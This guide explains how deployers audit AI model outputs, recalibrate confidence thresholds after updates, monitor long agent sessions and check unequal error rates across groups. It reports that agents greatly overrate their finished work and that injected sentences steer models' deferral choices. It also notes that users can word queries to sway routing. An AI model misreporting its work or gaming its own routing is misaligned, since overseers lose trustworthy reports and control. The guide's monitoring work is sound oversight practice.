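In the hospital group's example, the check against a drug reference left 78 wrong answers among the roughly 6,600 released each day, a rate of 1.2%. An audit of 300 answers would find three or four wrong ones on average. If the audit is spread over a month, an expert checks ten answers a day, which takes about an hour. That is too slow to catch a sudden fault, so the deployer should audit far more answers in the days after any change to the system.

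An expert can also concentrate on the answers most likely to be wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes methods that choose which AI outputs a person checks so that the overall error rate stays at a target. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated confidence scores. On four labelling tasks, error rates generally stayed close to the target, although the most efficient method was less cautious than the others on one set of images. A hospital could use such a method to catch more errors with the same staff. A small random sample is still worth checking, because it gives an estimate of the error rate that doesn't depend on any confidence score.

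Each task type needs its own audit. Suppose 95% of the released answers are factual with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are reasoning-heavy with an error rate of 10%. The pooled error rate is just under 1%, which looks fine despite the reasoning-heavy errors. A random sample of 300 answers would contain only about 15 reasoning-heavy ones. Even if all 15 were right, the error rate for that type could still be as high as 18%. To get the 1% assurance for both types, the expert has to check 300 answers of each.

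### A new model or new queries

A threshold suits only the model, prompt and mix of queries it was chosen for. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six models for deciding when an assistant should offer help. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold among them. In the worst case, a model's F1 score fell by 28 points when it used another model's threshold.

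The model can change without the deployer doing anything. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name, which the provider can point at updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Deployers should therefore request a fixed, dated version wherever the provider offers one, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends. That paper also recommends rerunning a fixed set of test items whenever the provider, version or settings change. If reliability falls materially, the user should pause or go back to the old version.

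Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, did such a rerun by having successive versions of the same models score research proposals. When Mistral-Small went from version 3.1 to 3.2, the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one. Zhang and Yang distinguish three faults, check for them in the order below, and give a different remedy for each.

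| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch together | More than half of the scores are the same number, or the scores barely separate good items from bad | Don't use the new version |
| Scores rank items differently | The two versions agree less with each other than each does with itself on a second run | Score everything again, or keep the old version |
| Scores shift up or down | More than 10% of items cross the threshold | Recalibrate the scores |

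The old version has to run twice because of the second fault. Otherwise, a deployer can't tell a real change from ordinary variation between runs.

Zhang and Yang's test takes about 200 calls to the model, but a small test can underestimate the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of 48 test proposals crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% of a larger set. Recalibrating on the 48 proposals reduced the larger set's figure to 19%. These were scores for other people's work rather than self-reports, so the changes may not be the same size for self-reports. But self-reports can bunch together in the same way, as Gemma 4's confidence ratings did.

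After an update, the deployer should recompute these figures for each task type:

- the share of answers that are right at each rating, which determines the threshold
- the AUROC
- coverage and selective accuracy at the current threshold
- the share of wrong drafts that reviewers correct, since a new model's errors may be harder to spot

An expert has to mark the new model's answers for this, because the old marks apply only where the answer hasn't changed.

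The next step is to run both versions on live queries while only the old one's answers reach users. Suppose that, out of 2,000 factual queries, the old version's ratings clear the threshold on 1,400 and the new version's on 1,500. Coverage would rise from 70% to 75%, with the new version accepting 160 queries that the old one deferred and deferring 60 that the old one accepted. The expert should mark all 160 first, because a reviewer checks them now and nobody would after the switch. If 24 are wrong, the error rate in that group is 15%, so the threshold is too low for a hospital that requires 90% accuracy. The expert should also mark a sample of the 1,340 queries that both versions accept, since the new version may have replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

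Editing a prompt can raise the error rate as much as changing the model. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on science questions, using a confidence score based on token probabilities. They wanted at most 10% of the accepted answers to be wrong, and the actual rate was 7.3%. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning and kept the threshold, the rate rose to 20.3%. A new threshold reduced it to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the original prompt more formally made almost no difference, so testing is the only way to know whether an edit matters.

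The queries can change too. Salem and colleagues set one threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half the questions were hard. Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the figure was 0% for both. This supports setting a threshold for each task type, but the same problem can occur within a task type if its queries get harder.

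Tracking the share of queries on each topic and the distribution of ratings lets the deployer spot a change in queries before any expert has marked an answer. If a hospital opens a children's ward, questions about doses per kilogram will jump on the first day. The software should defer these questions until experts have marked enough answers to set a threshold.

### Ratings that move for the wrong reasons

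A model's confidence can rise or fall when its chance of being right hasn't changed. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, studied a related problem in reasoning models that could answer a question or call a tool for help. They added one sentence to the end of each model's reasoning, either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model could continue reasoning before it chose. Everything before the added sentence was identical, so any difference in the choice came from that sentence.

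In nine open models and two sets of multi-step questions, doubt always led to more calls for help than confidence did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

Most of the changes were poorly targeted. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as well targeted if the model switched to asking for help on a question it got wrong alone, or switched to answering one it could get right. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, only 2 points better than changing decisions at random. In 17 of the 18 experiments, models given no inserted sentence did ask for help more often on questions they would have got wrong than on others, but the median difference was under 6 points.

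The researchers wrote the sentences, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's own written doubts have the same effect. It also measured decisions rather than numerical ratings. Still, the result is a good reason not to let a model control its own access to a stronger model or a reviewer, and to be suspicious of any text about how sure a model should be. Users may also word their queries to influence routing.

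The sign of this fault is a change in ratings without a matching change in accuracy. Suppose a developer adds "be decisive" to the system prompt, and the average rating on the fixed test set rises from 7.5 to 8.2 while the share of right answers stays at 90%. More answers will pass the threshold, even though they are no more likely to be right. The developer should remove the line or reset the threshold. It may also help to ask for the rating in a separate call that includes the query and the answer but not the reasoning, though Saxena and Upadhyay didn't test this.

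### Long agent sessions

A task can begin as a lookup and become a judgement. For example, a nurse asks for the starting dose of metformin, mentions the patient's latest kidney result, and then tells the assistant to draft the order. The first request is factual, but the order depends on whether the drug suits this patient. If the software labelled only the opening message, it would apply the threshold for factual answers to the order.

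The warning sign is a session still labeled factual when the assistant recommends something for a particular patient or takes an action. The software should label each step in light of the earlier ones, and once a session is labeled reasoning-heavy, it should keep that label. The software should also require a person's approval before any action that is hard to undo.

A drop in the model's own confidence would be a convenient sign that a session had gone wrong. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026) tested whether confidence drops this way on mathematics problems, using four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the model rated its confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each of 2,017 faulty solutions. The table shows how often confidence fell by at least 10 points at that mistake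 and at a comparable correct step.

| Model | Average confidence at the first mistake | Drop at the mistake | Drop at a correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.1% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A monitor that waited for such a drop would miss 91% of Llama's mistakes and at least 98% of the other models'. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the confidence ratings had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56. Step number better predicted whether a solution had already gone wrong, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74, because a longer solution has had more chances to fail. A fixed limit on the number of steps before a person checks the session may therefore work better than the model's ratings.

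False alarms also add up over a session. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and the first mistake in each solution comes at the sixth step, it will interrupt about 23% of solutions before the mistake. Over 30 correct steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 79%.

When an alarm flags a session, it is safer to send the session to a person than to prompt the model to reconsider its work. When Theron replaced the rating at a mistaken step with 10%, the models corrected 4 to 23 percentage points more of their mistakes than when the inserted rating was 95%. But the low rating also made them abandon correct work. With an added instruction to recheck earlier steps whenever confidence was low, Llama's success rate from correct steps fell by 23 points. For Llama, an alarm would have to be right at least 59% of the time to do more good than harm.

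These were small models working on mathematics without extended reasoning, so larger agents may monitor themselves better. But studies have also found that software agents greatly overrate their finished work.

Thresholds can also become outdated within a session. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked three models' stated confidence over five turns of conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change, yet calibration error rose significantly for two of the three. A threshold based on first answers may be wrong by the fifth turn, so experts should grade some answers from late in long sessions.

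*ReDAct* (2026) describes agents in which a small model passes uncertain steps to a large one. Once the large model has taken a step, the small model's uncertainty on later steps changes, so the number of deferrals differs slightly from the number planned. Setting the threshold on trial sessions with deferral already switched on corrects for this.

### Unequal service

Using one threshold for everyone can raise overall accuracy while leaving some groups with more errors. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this in five image and text datasets. In one, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered about half the queries instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to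 20. In a set of photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model answered fewer queries.

This happens when a model makes many confident mistakes on one group. Jones and colleagues give the example of chest X-rays that show fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It will then confidently miss the fluid in patients who don't have a tube yet, who most need the diagnosis. Raising the confidence threshold removes doubtful answers but keeps these confident mistakes.

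In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) measured both errors and referrals to people for a simple text classifier that sorted news in 16 African languages by topic. A single threshold met the 90% reliability target on average. The table shows the results for Somali, one of the languages where it worked worst.

| | One threshold for all languages | A threshold for Somali |
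|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels that were right | 79.5% | 94.4% |
| Articles sent to a person | 9.5% | 42.9% |

The separate threshold for Somali reduced errors but increased delays. If a review takes 24 minutes to arrive, the average delay would be about 10 minutes for a Somali article and less than 2 minutes for one in Nigerian Pidgin, where under 8% of articles are deferred. Lowering the Somali threshold would shorten the delay, but the errors would return. It would be better to have more reviewers who read Somali and a model that is better at the language.

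The worst results came from languages missing from the classifier's training data. In a separate test on tweets, the classifier labeled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets without help and got only 33.8% of those right, about the same as guessing among three labels. A hospital's assistant is a much larger model, but Kale's results on local Marathi questions suggest that language models have a similar weakness.

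Deferral rates can be similar across some groups and differ across others. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined models that predict whether pupils will answer questions correctly. With overall coverage at 80%, the models abstained on 19% to 22% of predictions for each gender, but on 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper doesn't call the age difference unfair, because it reflects how hard each group is to predict. Even if that is right, it would be little comfort to a group that always waits longer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, and that abstention can then widen existing disparities.

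The deployer can find these differences only by calculating errors, deferrals and waiting times for each group. An ordinary random audit will include too few people from small groups, so the software should sample extra answers from those groups. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 marked examples per language were enough to set a threshold. A hospital with a few common languages could mark that many with modest effort, though its stricter targets would need more examples.

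### Measures to track

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, points out that a deferral rate alone can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. The deployer therefore has to track reviewers' corrections and waiting times as well as the model's answers.

Combining the reviewers' findings with the audit shows how much the system reduces accepted errors compared with accepting every answer. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calculates this reduction. In the earlier example with 1,000 queries, accepting every answer released 130 errors and the cheapest policy released 28, a reduction of 78%.

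The software should calculate the measures below separately for factual and reasoning-heavy queries, and for each group of users where the numbers allow.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Queries answered without deferral, divided by all queries | A sudden change in either direction |
| Selective accuracy | Right answers divided by accepted answers, on the fixed test set | A fall after an update |
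| Audited error | Wrong answers divided by answers checked, in a random sample of released ones | An upper limit above the rate the deployer can tolerate |
| Reviewer correction rate | Drafts that reviewers change, divided by drafts they review | A fall while reviewers miss more planted errors |
| Waiting time | Median and slowest tenth, from query to reviewed answer | A rise for urgent queries or for one group |
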